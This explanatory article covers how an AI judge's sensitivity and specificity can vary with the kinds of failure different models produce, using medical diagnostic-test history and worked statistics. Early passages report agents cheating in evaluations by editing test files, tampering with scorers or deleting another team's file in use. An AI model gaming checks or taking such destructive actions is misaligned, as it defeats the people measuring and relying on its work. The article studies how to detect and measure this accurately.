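# Spectrum effects in AI judging: when compared models fail in different ways

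## What sensitivity and specificity mean for an AI judge

An AI judge is an AI model, usually a large language model (LLM), that reads another model's output and labels it as a failure or not. Testers use judges to count how often different models produce harmful or wrong outputs. Like a medical test, a judge misses some failures and flags some outputs that are fine. A test's error rates can vary with the cases it is used on, which medical researchers call the spectrum effect. In AI evaluation, this effect can make one model look safer than another only because its failures are harder to spot.

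In the usual set-up, two or more models answer the same prompts, a judge labels every output, and the testers rank the models by the share flagged. Testers use a judge mainly because of the volume of outputs. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used LLM reviewers to look for cheating in its evaluation transcripts because the number of models and benchmarks made reading every transcript by hand infeasible. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave models programming problems in an environment where cheating was easy, for instance by editing the test files, and used LLM judges as one of three ways to detect it. The judges were highly effective "in unambiguous cases" when checked against human review, and that qualification matters for what follows.

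The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes an example of such a ranking. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) cheat on ordinary work. It covers 20 models and gives the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, against 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the company ran each variant of a scenario five times, and the intervals are wide. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1%, for example, has a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Cheating in this benchmark includes conduct as different as tampering with the scorer and deleting a file that another team was still using.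 The tracker's front page doesn't specify whether a person, a program or an AI judge rules on each run, so these rates are not evidence that an AI judge has distorted a ranking.

### The two-by-two table

A failure is an output that breaks the stated standard by being harmful, unsafe or wrong. Testers check a judge against an expert label, which is a careful human decision on whether the output is a failure. Treating this label as the truth is an idealisation, since people disagree about what counts as harmful. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, assume that human labellers either agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disputes, and the definitions below need the same assumption.

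Suppose experts label 1,000 outputs and find 200 failures, and a judge then labels the same outputs. The counts are invented, but they give the judge the same error rates as the main example in Lee and colleagues' paper.

| | Expert label: failure | Expert label: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the output | 140 | 80 | 220 |
| Judge does not flag it | 60 | 720 | 780 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

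Sensitivity is the share of true failures that the judge flags, here 140 of 200, or 0.70. Specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that the judge leaves unflagged, here 720 of 800, or 0.90. The false-positive rate is one minus the specificity, or 0.10.

Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated within one column of the table, so they don't directly depend on how common failures are. If the experts had found 50 failures instead of 200, a judge with the same habits would still flag about 70% of them. Figures that combine the columns can change even when the judge doesn't. In the table, 64% of flagged outputs are real failures (140 of 220). With only 50 failures among the 1,000 outputs, the same judge would flag 35 of them and 95 acceptable outputs, and the share would drop to 27%. Overall agreement with the experts is an even worse summary, because this judge agrees with them on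 86% of outputs, while one that never flagged anything would agree on 80%.

In medicine the "positive" cases are the ones with the disease, so by analogy the positive cases here are the failures. Many papers on AI judges treat correct answers as positive instead, which swaps sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues, for example, describe their example judge as having a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The table shows the same judge with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9, because it treats failures as positive. When a paper that treats correct answers as positive reports low specificity (or a low "true negative rate"), the judge lets many failures through. The figures quoted from here on treat failures as positive, whatever convention the original paper used.

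### From the flagged rate to the true rate

The flagged rate that testers publish is a mixture of the judge's successes and its false alarms. Take a model whose true failure rate is 5%, and let the judge in the table label 1,000 of its outputs. Of the 50 failures, the judge flags 70%, which makes 35. Of the 950 acceptable outputs, it flags 10%, which makes 95. The flagged rate is therefore 130 in 1,000, or 13%, more than twice the true rate. In general:

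flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives a form that is easier to read:

flagged rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate

This is a straight line that starts at the false-positive rate, which is the failure rate the judge would report for a model that never failed. Its slope is sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that flags failures and acceptable outputs equally often, and 0.6 for the judge in the table.

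A second model with a true failure rate of 10% would get a flagged rate of 16%. The judge ranks the two models correctly, but the gap between them shrinks from 5 percentage points to 3, and a model that fails twice as often appears to fail only about a quarter more often. The direction of the error depends on the model's true failure rate. At 25%, this judge's misses and false alarms cancel out. The judge overstates failure for models below that rate and understates it for models above it.

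When failures are rare, the flagged rate depends mostly on specificity. If a model fails 1% of the time, a judge that wrongly flags only 1% of acceptable outputs will produce more false alarms than true detections unless it catches at least 99% of the failures. A very low flagged rate is fairly good evidence that the judge raises few false alarms on that model, because false alarms would raise the rate. It doesn't provide similar evidence of high sensitivity, because the rate doesn't include missed failures.

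If the testers know the judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can run the equation backwards:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Here it recovers both models' true rates exactly, giving (0.13 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ 0.6 = 0.05 for the first and (0.16 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ 0.6 = 0.10 for the second.

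The correction recovers both models' true rates exactly because the example uses the judge's true error rates. In practice, testers estimate those error rates from a validation set, a sample of outputs labeled by both an expert and the judge, and dividing by J magnifies any error in the estimates. Suppose the 1,000 outputs in the table are the validation set, and the judge labels another 1,000 outputs from each model. By the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0% to 10% for the first model and from roughly 5% to 15% for the second. Judging more outputs would narrow these intervals, but even with an unlimited number, the first model's estimate would still have a margin of error of more than 3 points either way, all of it from the validation set.

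Lee and colleagues brought the correction to AI judging in 2025 and tested it in two ways. The first was a set of simulations using the judge described above, with 1,000 test outputs and 200 validation outputs. The usual intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The second test used data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better response. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction reduced the error in the estimated win rates of all six models they examined. They used a random tenth of the human-labelled pairs for validation and the rest for testing, so the result is good evidence that the correction works in the easy case, where validation and test outputs come from the same pool.

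In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the Rogan–Gladen formula with prediction-powered inference, which corrects the judge's average error without estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. They proved that the Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise in large samples. That result gives a tester with fresh expert labels for every model little reason to prefer Rogan–Gladen. Its appeal is that a tester might be able to measure the judge once and reuse the result many times.

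### When a measured accuracy carries over

That prospect assumes that the sensitivity and specificity measured on one set of outputs hold for another. Testers have a strong motive to assume this, because if every new model needs its own expert labels, much of the saving from using a judge disappears, and the labels might be more useful as a direct count of failures. On Chatbot Arena, Lee and colleagues found that none of the seven judges they tried was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise than one made by using the same number of human labels directly on the outputs under test. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval.

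Lee and colleagues also state that reuse is valid exactly when the probability of each verdict, given the truth, is the same in the validation set and the test set. The judge must flag the same share of failures in both sets, and the same share of acceptable outputs. The failure rates themselves can differ by any amount. In one simulation, they held the test set's failure rate at 50% and varied the validation set's from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed close to the true value throughout, while the alternatives they compared, including prediction-powered inference, moved away from it whenever the two failure rates differed.

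The simplest way to meet the condition is for the verdict to depend only on the truth, so that every failure has the same chance of being flagged, whichever model wrote it and whatever form it takes. Lee and colleagues support the assumption by noting that testers use the same judge and instructions on both sets. That reason seems too weak, because sensitivity is an average over the failures in the validation set, and a fixed judge can have a different sensitivity on different outputs. If the judge catches blatant failures more often than subtle ones, a validation set full of blatant failures will give a figure that is too high for a model whose failures are mostly subtle.

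The paper concedes much of this in an appendix, which says that response length, style or prompt type may affect the judge differently in the two sets, and that the correction then loses its guarantee. For future work, it suggests measuring the judge separately within groups, such as short and long responses, correcting within each group and adding up the results. This condition is weaker than the original because it lets the verdict depend on the group as well as the truth.

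Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested how well the stronger condition holds between real models. The test compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions with known answers, using Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B as judges. In biology, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's, but both judges were far better at grading Qwen's answers. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's, which is close to guessing. Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.53 on Qwen's answers and 0.18 on Gemma 3's. Both judges caught an especially small share of Gemma 3's wrong answers.

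Fiedler then applied the correction with one shared set of error rates for both models. With Mistral Large as the judge, the corrected scores put Gemma 3 behind by 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, they put it behind by 22 points. The raw scores also had the order wrong, but only by 12 or 13 points, so the correction made the error larger, and the Mistral Large interval wrongly ruled out Gemma 3 being ahead. Measuring the judge's error rates separately on each model removed this false confidence but left almost no information about the difference, since the interval with Mistral Large ran from about −64 to +53 points.

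Biology was an extreme case, and a careful tester would have noticed that the two values of J differed. The mathematics results are in some ways more troubling. The models were only 0.3 points apart, and the judges' J did not differ detectably between them. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 9 points under one judge and 6 under the other, with intervals that excluded zero. A mismatch too small to detect in the validation data can evidently decide a close comparison, because the formula divides by J, which enlarges the mismatch.

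These figures don't show why the judges did worse on Gemma 3. Its wrong answers in biology may have been more plausible than Qwen's, so that any judge would have missed more of them. Or the judges may have responded to something in Gemma 3's writing that had no bearing on whether its answers were right. Favouritism might explain the result for the judge from Gemma 3's own family, but not for Mistral Large, which belongs to neither model's family and showed the same pattern.

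## How medicine found that a test's accuracy depends on the cases

By the late 1970s, medical researchers had worked out that a test can miss more disease in one group of patients than in another because the disease is harder to detect there. They learned this from a series of new tests that did almost perfectly in their first published studies and then much worse when other hospitals tried them. In *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests* (1978), David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein attributed much of this drop to how researchers chose their patients. Early studies tended to compare people who were plainly ill with people who were plainly well, but doctors mostly need a test for patients in between, who have a mild or early form of the disease, or a different illness that looks like it.

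One of their two examples was carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a substance that bowel tumours release into the blood. Researchers in Montreal had found it in 35 of 36 patients with cancer of the colon or rectum, and in none of the healthy people they tested. In 1972, LeBel, Deodhar and Brown reported the Cleveland Clinic's results with the test in *Evaluation of a radioimmunoassay for carcinoembryonic antigen of the human digestive system*. A first round, which had technical problems, detected 65% of colorectal cancers. An improved version detected 82%, but it also gave positive results for 14 of 18 patients with deep inflammation of the bowel wall, 6 of 8 with chronic colitis and 8 of 12 with diverticulitis. None of these patients had cancer in their tissue samples, and they are the kind of patient a doctor would most want to tell apart from cancer patients.

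Another group had found only one positive result among 41 patients with colitis, and that patient turned out to have cancer. LeBel and colleagues suspected that the results differed because their own patients were extremely ill and needed surgery, while most of the other group's were outpatients. The Montreal laboratory also tested some of the same samples and got positive results for all six patients with inflamed bowels, so an error in Cleveland is unlikely to explain the difference.

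The original study had a similar problem with its cancer patients, most of whom had advanced tumours. Later work found CEA much less reliable for early tumours, which a screening test most needs to find. The first evidence was mixed. LeBel and colleagues found no link between tumour stage and antigen level, but the group whose study included outpatients did.

Ransohoff and Feinstein's other example, the nitro-blue tetrazolium test, looked for bacterial infection by checking whether a patient's white blood cells turned a yellow dye blue. Here too, early enthusiasm gave way to reports of false positives and false negatives. Ransohoff and Feinstein called for tests to be evaluated on a broad spectrum of patients, including mild to severe cases of the disease and people with conditions that resemble it. They treated bias as a separate problem, and to prevent it they wanted the people reading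 the test not to know the diagnosis. According to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016), Ransohoff and Feinstein never used the phrase "spectrum bias". Later writers took it from their paper because it discussed both spectrum and bias.

### How much accuracy can vary

Lachs and colleagues measured the variation directly in *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992). They studied the dipstick test for urinary tract infection, a strip that reacts to an enzyme from white blood cells or to nitrite, which bacteria produce. The patients were 366 consecutive adults at an emergency department and walk-in clinic. Before testing, each patient's clinician recorded the symptoms and estimated the probability of infection. The laboratory then ran the dipstick and a bacterial culture, whose result the researchers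 treated as correct.

The dipstick had a sensitivity of 0.92 among the 107 patients whose clinicians had put the probability of infection above 50%, and 0.56 among the other 259. The laboratory staff didn't know what the clinicians had written, so their expectations can't explain the gap. The infections probably differed, since the first group had many of the typical symptoms. Similarly, an AI judge may not be told which model wrote an output. This can prevent favouritism, but it doesn't make subtle failures easier to see.

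A study of *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that infects the stomach, is closer to a comparison between two models because it compares infection rates in two populations. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* (Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues, 2009) examined 106 people in Portugal and 102 in Mozambique, all with indigestion. For both countries, the same experienced pathologists looked for the bacterium in stomach tissue, a method called histology. The researchers checked the results against PCR, which detects the bacterium's DNA.

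| | Portugal | Mozambique |
|---|---|---|
| Infection rate by PCR | 98.1% | 93.1% |
| Infection rate by histology | 95.3% | 63.7% |
| Sensitivity of histology | 96.2% | 66.3% |

From histology alone, infection would have seemed far less common in Mozambique than in Portugal. The gap was almost 32 percentage points by histology but 5 by PCR. Correcting the Mozambican rate with the sensitivity measured in Portugal would hardly have helped. Assuming no false positives, it would have raised the rate from 63.7% to 66% (63.7% / 0.962).

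Lunet and colleagues think the likely reason is that the Mozambican infections were lighter, with fewer bacteria for the pathologists to see. Among infections that both methods found, 20.6% were mild in Mozambique and 5.0% in Portugal. That is suggestive, but they could grade only the infections that histology had detected, so the percentages leave out the ones it missed, which matter most for the explanation. The laboratories also prepared the PCR samples differently. If that caused PCR to miss infections in Mozambique, the true rates would be even closer together than those in the table.

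Results like these make it hard to say that a test has a single sensitivity. Barton, Ethier and colleagues (2017), in *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance*, argue that sensitivity has no definite value until someone specifies the group of people it refers to. They use the example of rheumatoid arthritis. Suppose 80% of patients have a certain antibody in their blood and 20% don't. A test that detects the antibody perfectly will have a sensitivity of 80%, but no single patient has an 80% chance of a positive result, because the antibody's presence or absence settles each result. In juvenile arthritis, the antibody is less common when the disease starts early, so the test's sensitivity is lower in younger patients even though the test works the same way. An AI judge with a sensitivity of 0.70 could likewise be catching every failure of some kinds and none of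 the others.

The hidden groups can also be different diseases that share a label. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a textbook chapter by Thomas Newman and Michael Kohn (2020), describes a prenatal ultrasound sign, the absence of the nasal bone at 13 weeks. The bone was absent in 229 of 333 fetuses with Down syndrome (69%), but in only 95 of 295 with other chromosomal abnormalities (32%). The sensitivity for "any chromosomal abnormality" is 52%, which matches neither group and would change if the mix of the two groups changed.

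### Why accuracy moves with prevalence

Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) published the largest study of the subject, *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*. They collected 6,909 studies of test accuracy from 552 meta-analyses and sorted the studies within each meta-analysis into quarters by prevalence, the share of people tested who have the disease. Sensitivity rose steadily from the lowest quarter to the highest, and specificity fell. The odds that a test would detect a diseased person were 1.47 times as high in the highest quarter as in the lowest, and the odds that it would clear a person without the disease were 0.47 times as high. With changes of that size, a test that starts with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would end with about 85% and 81%.

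Neither measure depends directly on how common the disease is, but when that changes, the kind of patient usually changes too.

Usher-Smith and colleagues use a simulation to show how this happens. Each simulated person has a true level of some trait, such as blood glucose, and counts as diseased if that level is at or above a threshold. The test measures the level with some error, so most of the people it misclassifies are close to the threshold. If the whole population's levels go up, more people cross the threshold and prevalence rises. The diseased people are then further above the threshold on average, and so easier to detect, while the healthy people are closer to it and easier to mistake for diseased. Sensitivity therefore rises and specificity falls, as Murad and colleagues found.

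They then simulated a population with two clusters, one well below the threshold and one well above it. When 20% of people had the disease, the test had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 99%, compared with 85% and 95% in the first population at the same prevalence. Prevalence therefore can't have caused the difference. The two-cluster population had fewer people near the threshold. It resembles the sample in a study that takes its patients from a hospital and its healthy people from the community, the kind of design that made early tests look so good.

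Prevalence and sensitivity can also move in opposite directions. The UCSF chapter gives the example of prostate cancer in places where blood screening is widespread. Screening finds many small tumours, so the recorded prevalence goes up. A doctor can't feel most of these tumours, so the sensitivity of a physical examination goes down. With iron deficiency, the two rise together. The condition is both more common and more severe in Tanzania than in the United States, and pale skin is probably a more sensitive sign of it there, though it may also be less specific because malaria and HIV can make children pale too.

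Murad and colleagues suggest using prevalence as a warning sign. If prevalence among a doctor's own patients is very different from prevalence in the published study, the patients may differ in other ways too, and the published accuracy may not apply to them. They don't claim that spectrum explains the whole pattern, since imperfect reference tests and different cut-offs could also contribute. Only 14 of the 92 reviews they drew on discussed spectrum, so the rest could not help determine how much it contributes.

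The warning sign is similar for AI judges. In the simulation by Lee and colleagues, the failure rate could change without harm because the judge's sensitivity and specificity stayed fixed. But a large difference in failure rates between real models is a reason to suspect that their failures differ in kind. Similar failure rates offer little reassurance, as the Portuguese and Mozambican samples show.

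### Effect or bias?

Lachs and colleagues used "spectrum bias" for any difference in sensitivity or specificity between groups of patients. Stephanie Mulherin and William Miller objected to this usage in *Spectrum Bias or Spectrum Effect?* (2002). If a dipstick detects 92% of infections in one group and 56% in another, both figures are correct and reporting them is not biased. Mulherin and Miller call this variation an effect. It becomes a bias only when researchers ignore it, for instance by giving a single average that readers then apply to a different mix of patients.

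Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, use a different test, which they took from earlier work by Goehring and colleagues. They count a difference between groups as a bias only if it also changes the likelihood ratios, the numbers that tell a doctor how much to learn from a result:

positive likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

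negative likelihood ratio = (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity

Multiplying the odds of disease before the test by one of these ratios gives the odds after it. The AI judge in the earlier two-by-two table, with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90, has a positive likelihood ratio of 7. There were 200 failures and 800 acceptable outputs, so the odds that an output was a failure were 0.25. A flag raises the odds to 1.75, or a probability of 64%, which matches the share of flagged outputs in the table that were real failures.

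Elie and Coste applied their definition to cervical smear tests from 1,781 women. All the women also had a colposcopy (a close examination of the cervix), followed by a biopsy if it showed anything abnormal. Some were attending routine screening, and others had come to a referral clinic after an abnormal smear. Pathologists read each slide twice, first in the normal way and then without knowing the woman's history.

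| Setting and reading | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive likelihood ratio | Negative likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening, normal reading | 70% | 94% | 12.3 | 0.32 |
| Referral clinic, normal reading | 93% | 60% | 2.3 | 0.12 |
| Screening, blind reading | 75% | 92% | 9.0 | 0.27 |
| Referral clinic, blind reading | 89% | 77% | 3.9 | 0.14 |

In the normal reading, a positive smear was much stronger evidence of disease at screening than at the referral clinic. Blind reading reduced the gap in sensitivity from 23 points to 14 and the gap in specificity from 34 points to 15. Some of the difference therefore seems to have come from what the pathologists knew, and the rest from the women and their slides. This is a useful precedent for AI judging because it shows that a reader's expectations and a spectrum effect can both affect the same data, and that a blind second reading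 can help separate them.

Elie and Coste then used regression models to adjust for several characteristics at once. In the normal reading, age affected sensitivity and specificity but had no detectable influence on the likelihood ratios. They classify this as an effect without a bias.

That category is narrower than it sounds. The two likelihood ratios together determine both specificity and sensitivity:

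specificity = (positive ratio − 1) ÷ (positive ratio − negative ratio)

Sensitivity then follows from the definition of the positive ratio, so two groups with the same pair of ratios must have the same sensitivity and specificity, unless the test is no better than chance. Age presumably changed at least one ratio, but by too little for the adjusted model to detect. In the unadjusted figures, the positive ratio was 11.7 for women under 35 and 6.8 for older women.

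An exact case of an effect without a bias is possible for one test result at a time. In this invented example, 20% of the people in each group have the disease:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Positive likelihood ratio | 9 | 9 |
| Negative likelihood ratio | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 69% | 69% |
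| Share of people with a negative result who have the disease | 3% | 13% |
| Share of people who test positive | 26% | 13% |

The test detects half as much of the disease in group B, but a positive result means the same thing in both groups. A doctor whose patient has tested positive can safely ignore the patient's group. A negative result, however, is much less reassuring in group B.

### From one patient to two rates

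Suppose instead that the groups are the outputs of two models, and the test is an AI judge. Both models fail 20% of the time, and a flag is equally likely to be correct for either. The testers would still report failure rates of 26% and 13% and conclude that one model fails twice as often as the other.

Likelihood ratios don't protect against this, because they help a doctor estimate how likely a patient is to have the disease given a test result. Testers comparing models want to know how two failure rates compare, and the flagged rate depends directly on sensitivity. If both models failed 20% of the time and specificity were 0.90 for both, sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.45 would give flagged rates of 26% and 17%.

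A comparison can also be right by coincidence. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.80 would also flag 26% of the outputs from a model that fails 20% of the time, because its extra false alarms replace the failures it misses. A comparison with model A would correctly find no difference, although only 38% of the outputs flagged for the second model would be real failures.

Elie and Coste's definition would suit someone who uses a judge to decide whether to block a particular output, since that person is in the doctor's position. Mulherin and Miller's distinction is more useful for comparing models. In their terms, the spectrum effect is the variation in a judge's accuracy across kinds of output, and spectrum bias is the error testers make when they apply accuracy measured on one mix of outputs to a different mix.

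Ransohoff and Feinstein's demand for a broad spectrum of cases carries over to AI judging only in part. A validation set with both blatant and subtle failures will keep testers from overrating a judge as badly as doctors once overrated CEA, but it still produces an average. Willis (2008) raises this problem for family doctors in *Spectrum bias*. Studies tend to report average accuracy across broad populations, which can be wrong both for an individual patient and for a whole practice whose patients differ from those in the study. Two models that fail in different ways are like two such practices, so one average may be wrong for both.

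Doctors have one advantage over testers, because they can usually see a patient's age and symptoms before the test and can look for accuracy figures from similar patients. Testers know which model wrote each output, but they can't tell from the judge's flags alone what kinds of failure a model produces, because the flags don't include the failures the judge misses.

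## How a neutral judge can miss more of one model's failures

A judge can treat two models' outputs exactly the same way and still miss far more of one model's failures. This happens when some kinds of failure are harder for the judge to catch and one model produces more of those failures.

### What makes a judge source-neutral

Suppose testers divide outputs into strata, groups that are alike in some feature that affects the judge's accuracy, such as how hard a failure is to recognise. A judge is source-neutral if, for outputs with the same expert label in the same stratum, the probability of a flag doesn't depend on which model wrote the output:

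P(flag | truth, stratum, model) = P(flag | truth, stratum)

The vertical bar means "given". The judge must be as likely to flag a subtle failure from model A as one from model B, and the same goes for acceptable outputs. This definition resembles the weaker condition that Lee and colleagues left for future work, except that it compares two models instead of a validation set and a test set.

Whether a judge counts as neutral depends on how testers divide failures into strata. If they use no strata, the definition requires every model's failures to have the same overall chance of a flag, and a judge that is even-handed within each kind of failure can seem to violate it. If the strata are very narrow, any judge would pass, because a stratum such as "failures in model B's usual style" contains only B's outputs.

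For this reason, it seems best to define strata by what is wrong with the output and how visible the problem is, and to leave out marks of authorship. Some features are hard to place under this definition. For example, if one model tends to open harmful answers with a long safety warning, the warning may make the harm harder to notice, but it also indicates which model wrote the answer. Testers have to choose how to treat such features and state their choice.

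### Sensitivity as a weighted average

A model's failure mix is the share of its true failures that falls in each stratum. The judge's sensitivity on a model is the chance that it flags a randomly chosen failure from that model. That failure falls in a given stratum with a probability equal to the stratum's share of the mix, and the judge then flags it with a probability equal to its sensitivity in that stratum. Adding up the strata gives the mixture formula:

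sensitivity on a model = sum over strata of (share of the model's failures in the stratum × sensitivity in the stratum)

Because the judge is neutral, the same stratum sensitivities appear in every model's sum. The formula also supports the argument by Barton and colleagues that a test has no single sensitivity, because the average has no weights until the mix of strata is specified.

Subtracting one model's sum from the other's gives the gap between them:

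gap = sum over strata of (A's share − B's share) × sensitivity in the stratum

The gap can be nonzero only if the judge's sensitivity varies across strata and the two models' mixes differ. If the judge is equally sensitive in every stratum, the differences between the models' shares cancel, because each model's shares add up to one. If the mixes are identical, every term is zero.

These conditions also guarantee a gap when there are only two strata, but with three or more the differences can cancel. Suppose a judge catches 90%, 60% and 30% of the failures in three strata. If one model's failures are split evenly between the easiest and hardest strata, and another's are all in the middle one, the judge catches 60% of each model's failures.

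Specificity likewise depends on the mix of acceptable outputs, and differences in it can matter more than differences in sensitivity. In Fiedler's biology test, Mistral Large caught 35% of Gemma 3's wrong answers and 40% of Qwen's. But it flagged 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers and only 1% of Qwen's, and this gap accounted for most of the difference in J. The example below holds specificity fixed so that only the failures differ.

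### Two models that fail equally often

In this invented example, models A and B each fail on 10% of outputs. Of A's failures, 80% are overt and 20% are subtle, and B's mix is the reverse. A source-neutral judge catches 95% of overt failures and 40% of subtle ones, and its specificity is 98% for both models. The judges in *EvilGenie* also did best in unambiguous cases.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Model A | Model B |
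|---|---|---|
| Overt failures | 80 | 20 |
| Subtle failures | 20 | 80 |
| Overt failures flagged (95%) | 76 | 19 |
| Subtle failures flagged (40%) | 8 | 32 |
| All failures flagged | 84 | 51 |
| Acceptable outputs flagged (2% of 900) | 18 | 18 |
| Total flagged | 102 | 69 |

The judge's sensitivity is 0.84 on model A and 0.51 on model B. The mixture formula gives the same figures: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.84, and 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.51.

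The judge flags 10.2% of A's outputs and 6.9% of B's, so B appears to fail about a third less often than A, even though they fail equally often. Judging more outputs would only make the testers more confident in the wrong answer. Model A's flagged rate is almost exactly right only because its 18 false alarms happen to roughly cancel out its 16 missed failures.

The judge can also hide a real difference. B's true failure rate would have to reach 16.7% before its flagged rate matched A's, so B could fail up to two-thirds more often than A and still look no worse. The same problem can arise when testers compare two versions of one model. If an update changed A's mix of failures into B's without preventing any failures, the flagged rate would drop from 10.2% to 6.9%, and the update would appear to have made the model safer.

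### Why a shared correction makes it worse

The Rogan–Gladen formula corrects a flagged rate for the judge's errors, so it might seem to be the remedy. Suppose the testers validate the judge on equal numbers of outputs from both models, mixed together. Across the two models the judge catches 135 of 200 failures, a pooled sensitivity of 0.675. With a specificity of 0.98, J is 0.655, and the corrected rates are:

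Model A: (0.102 − 0.02) ÷ 0.655 = 12.5%

Model B: (0.069 − 0.02) ÷ 0.655 = 7.5%

The correction widens the gap from 3.3 percentage points to 5.0. The two corrected rates average exactly 10%, so the correction works for the two models taken together, but each model's rate is off by 2.5 points, in opposite directions.

The gap widens because the formula divides by J, which is meant to restore real differences that an imperfect judge has shrunk. Here the models have no true gap, and the 3.3 points come entirely from the difference in sensitivity, so dividing by J enlarges a false gap.

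Changing the method doesn't help. Fiedler showed that any method that would recover the true differences between models when the judge has the same error rates on all of them must divide by J. Prediction-powered inference becomes the Rogan–Gladen formula when it is adapted to use shared error rates.

The size of the damage depends on where the testers got their sensitivity figure:

| Sensitivity measured on | Corrected rate, A | Corrected rate, B | Gap (points) |
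|---|---|---|---|
| Model A only | 10.0% | 6.0% | 4.0 |
| Both models, pooled | 12.5% | 7.5% | 5.0 |
| Model B only | 16.7% | 10.0% | 6.7 |
| Each model separately | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0 |

When specificity is the same for both models, a simple formula gives each error in the table:

error = true rate × (sensitivity on the model − sensitivity used) ÷ J used

For model A with the pooled figure, this is 0.10 × (0.84 − 0.675) ÷ 0.655, or 2.5 points. The formula is a special case of Fiedler's, which has a second term for differences in specificity. Fiedler's test used labels for Qwen alone, as if Qwen were an established model and Gemma 3 a new one with no labels yet. In mathematics, with Mistral Large as the judge, the correction put Gemma 3's accuracy 7.3 points too low, and the full formula accounts for 5.4 of those points. Fiedler attributes the rest to noise in a small validation set.

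Measuring the judge separately on each model removes the error, but it requires expert labels for every model. Another option is to correct within strata. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that evaluations can become biased when a judge's performance is uneven, and it offers a stratified version of its method.

### How large the gap can be

The gap in sensitivity has an upper limit that depends on only two numbers:

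gap ≤ (highest stratum sensitivity − lowest stratum sensitivity) × total variation distance between the mixes

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' shares. It equals the smallest share of one model's failures that would have to move to a different stratum to match the other model's mix. It is 0 when the mixes are identical and 1 when the models' failures have no stratum in common. For A and B it is half of 0.6 + 0.6, or 0.6, so 60 of A's 100 failures would have to change from overt to subtle to match B's mix.

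Pairing each of A's 100 failures with one of B's, overt with overt and subtle with subtle where possible, shows why the limit holds. This gives 20 pairs of overt failures and 20 pairs of subtle ones. The other 60 pairs each contain an overt failure from A and a subtle one from B. In the 40 matched pairs, a neutral judge is equally likely to flag either failure. In each of the other 60, it has a 0.95 chance of flagging A's failure and a 0.40 chance of flagging B's, a difference of 0.55. The overall gap is therefore 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33, which is the difference between 0.84 and 0.51.

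The pairing works for any number of strata, but with more than two, the chances within a mismatched pair may differ by less than the full range, or the differences may go in opposite directions from pair to pair. *Partially ordered models* (2010), a paper in probability theory, proves the general inequality and shows that it is exact for two categories. With more categories, the limit can be far above the actual gap. In the earlier example with sensitivities of 90%, 60% and 30%, the distance between the mixes is 1 and the limit is 0.60, but the actual gap is zero.

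A tester with only partial information can still use the limit. Sensitivities can't differ by more than 1, so the gap can't exceed the distance between the mixes. If that distance is 0.1, a neutral judge's gap is at most 10 points, and the gap for the judge in the example is at most 5.5 points. When two models have the same true failure rate and the judge has the same specificity on both, the largest possible gap in flagged rates is the limit times the true failure rate, here 0.10 × 0.33 = 3.3 points.

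The limit has to be calculated from the mix of all true failures, including the ones the judge misses. If testers estimated the mixes from caught failures alone, they would find that 90% of A's (76 of 84) and 37% of B's (19 of 51) were overt. This would give a distance of 0.53 and a limit of 0.29, which is smaller than the true gap. For a reliable estimate, testers need expert labels on some of the outputs the judge didn't flag.

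### Cases that test the definition

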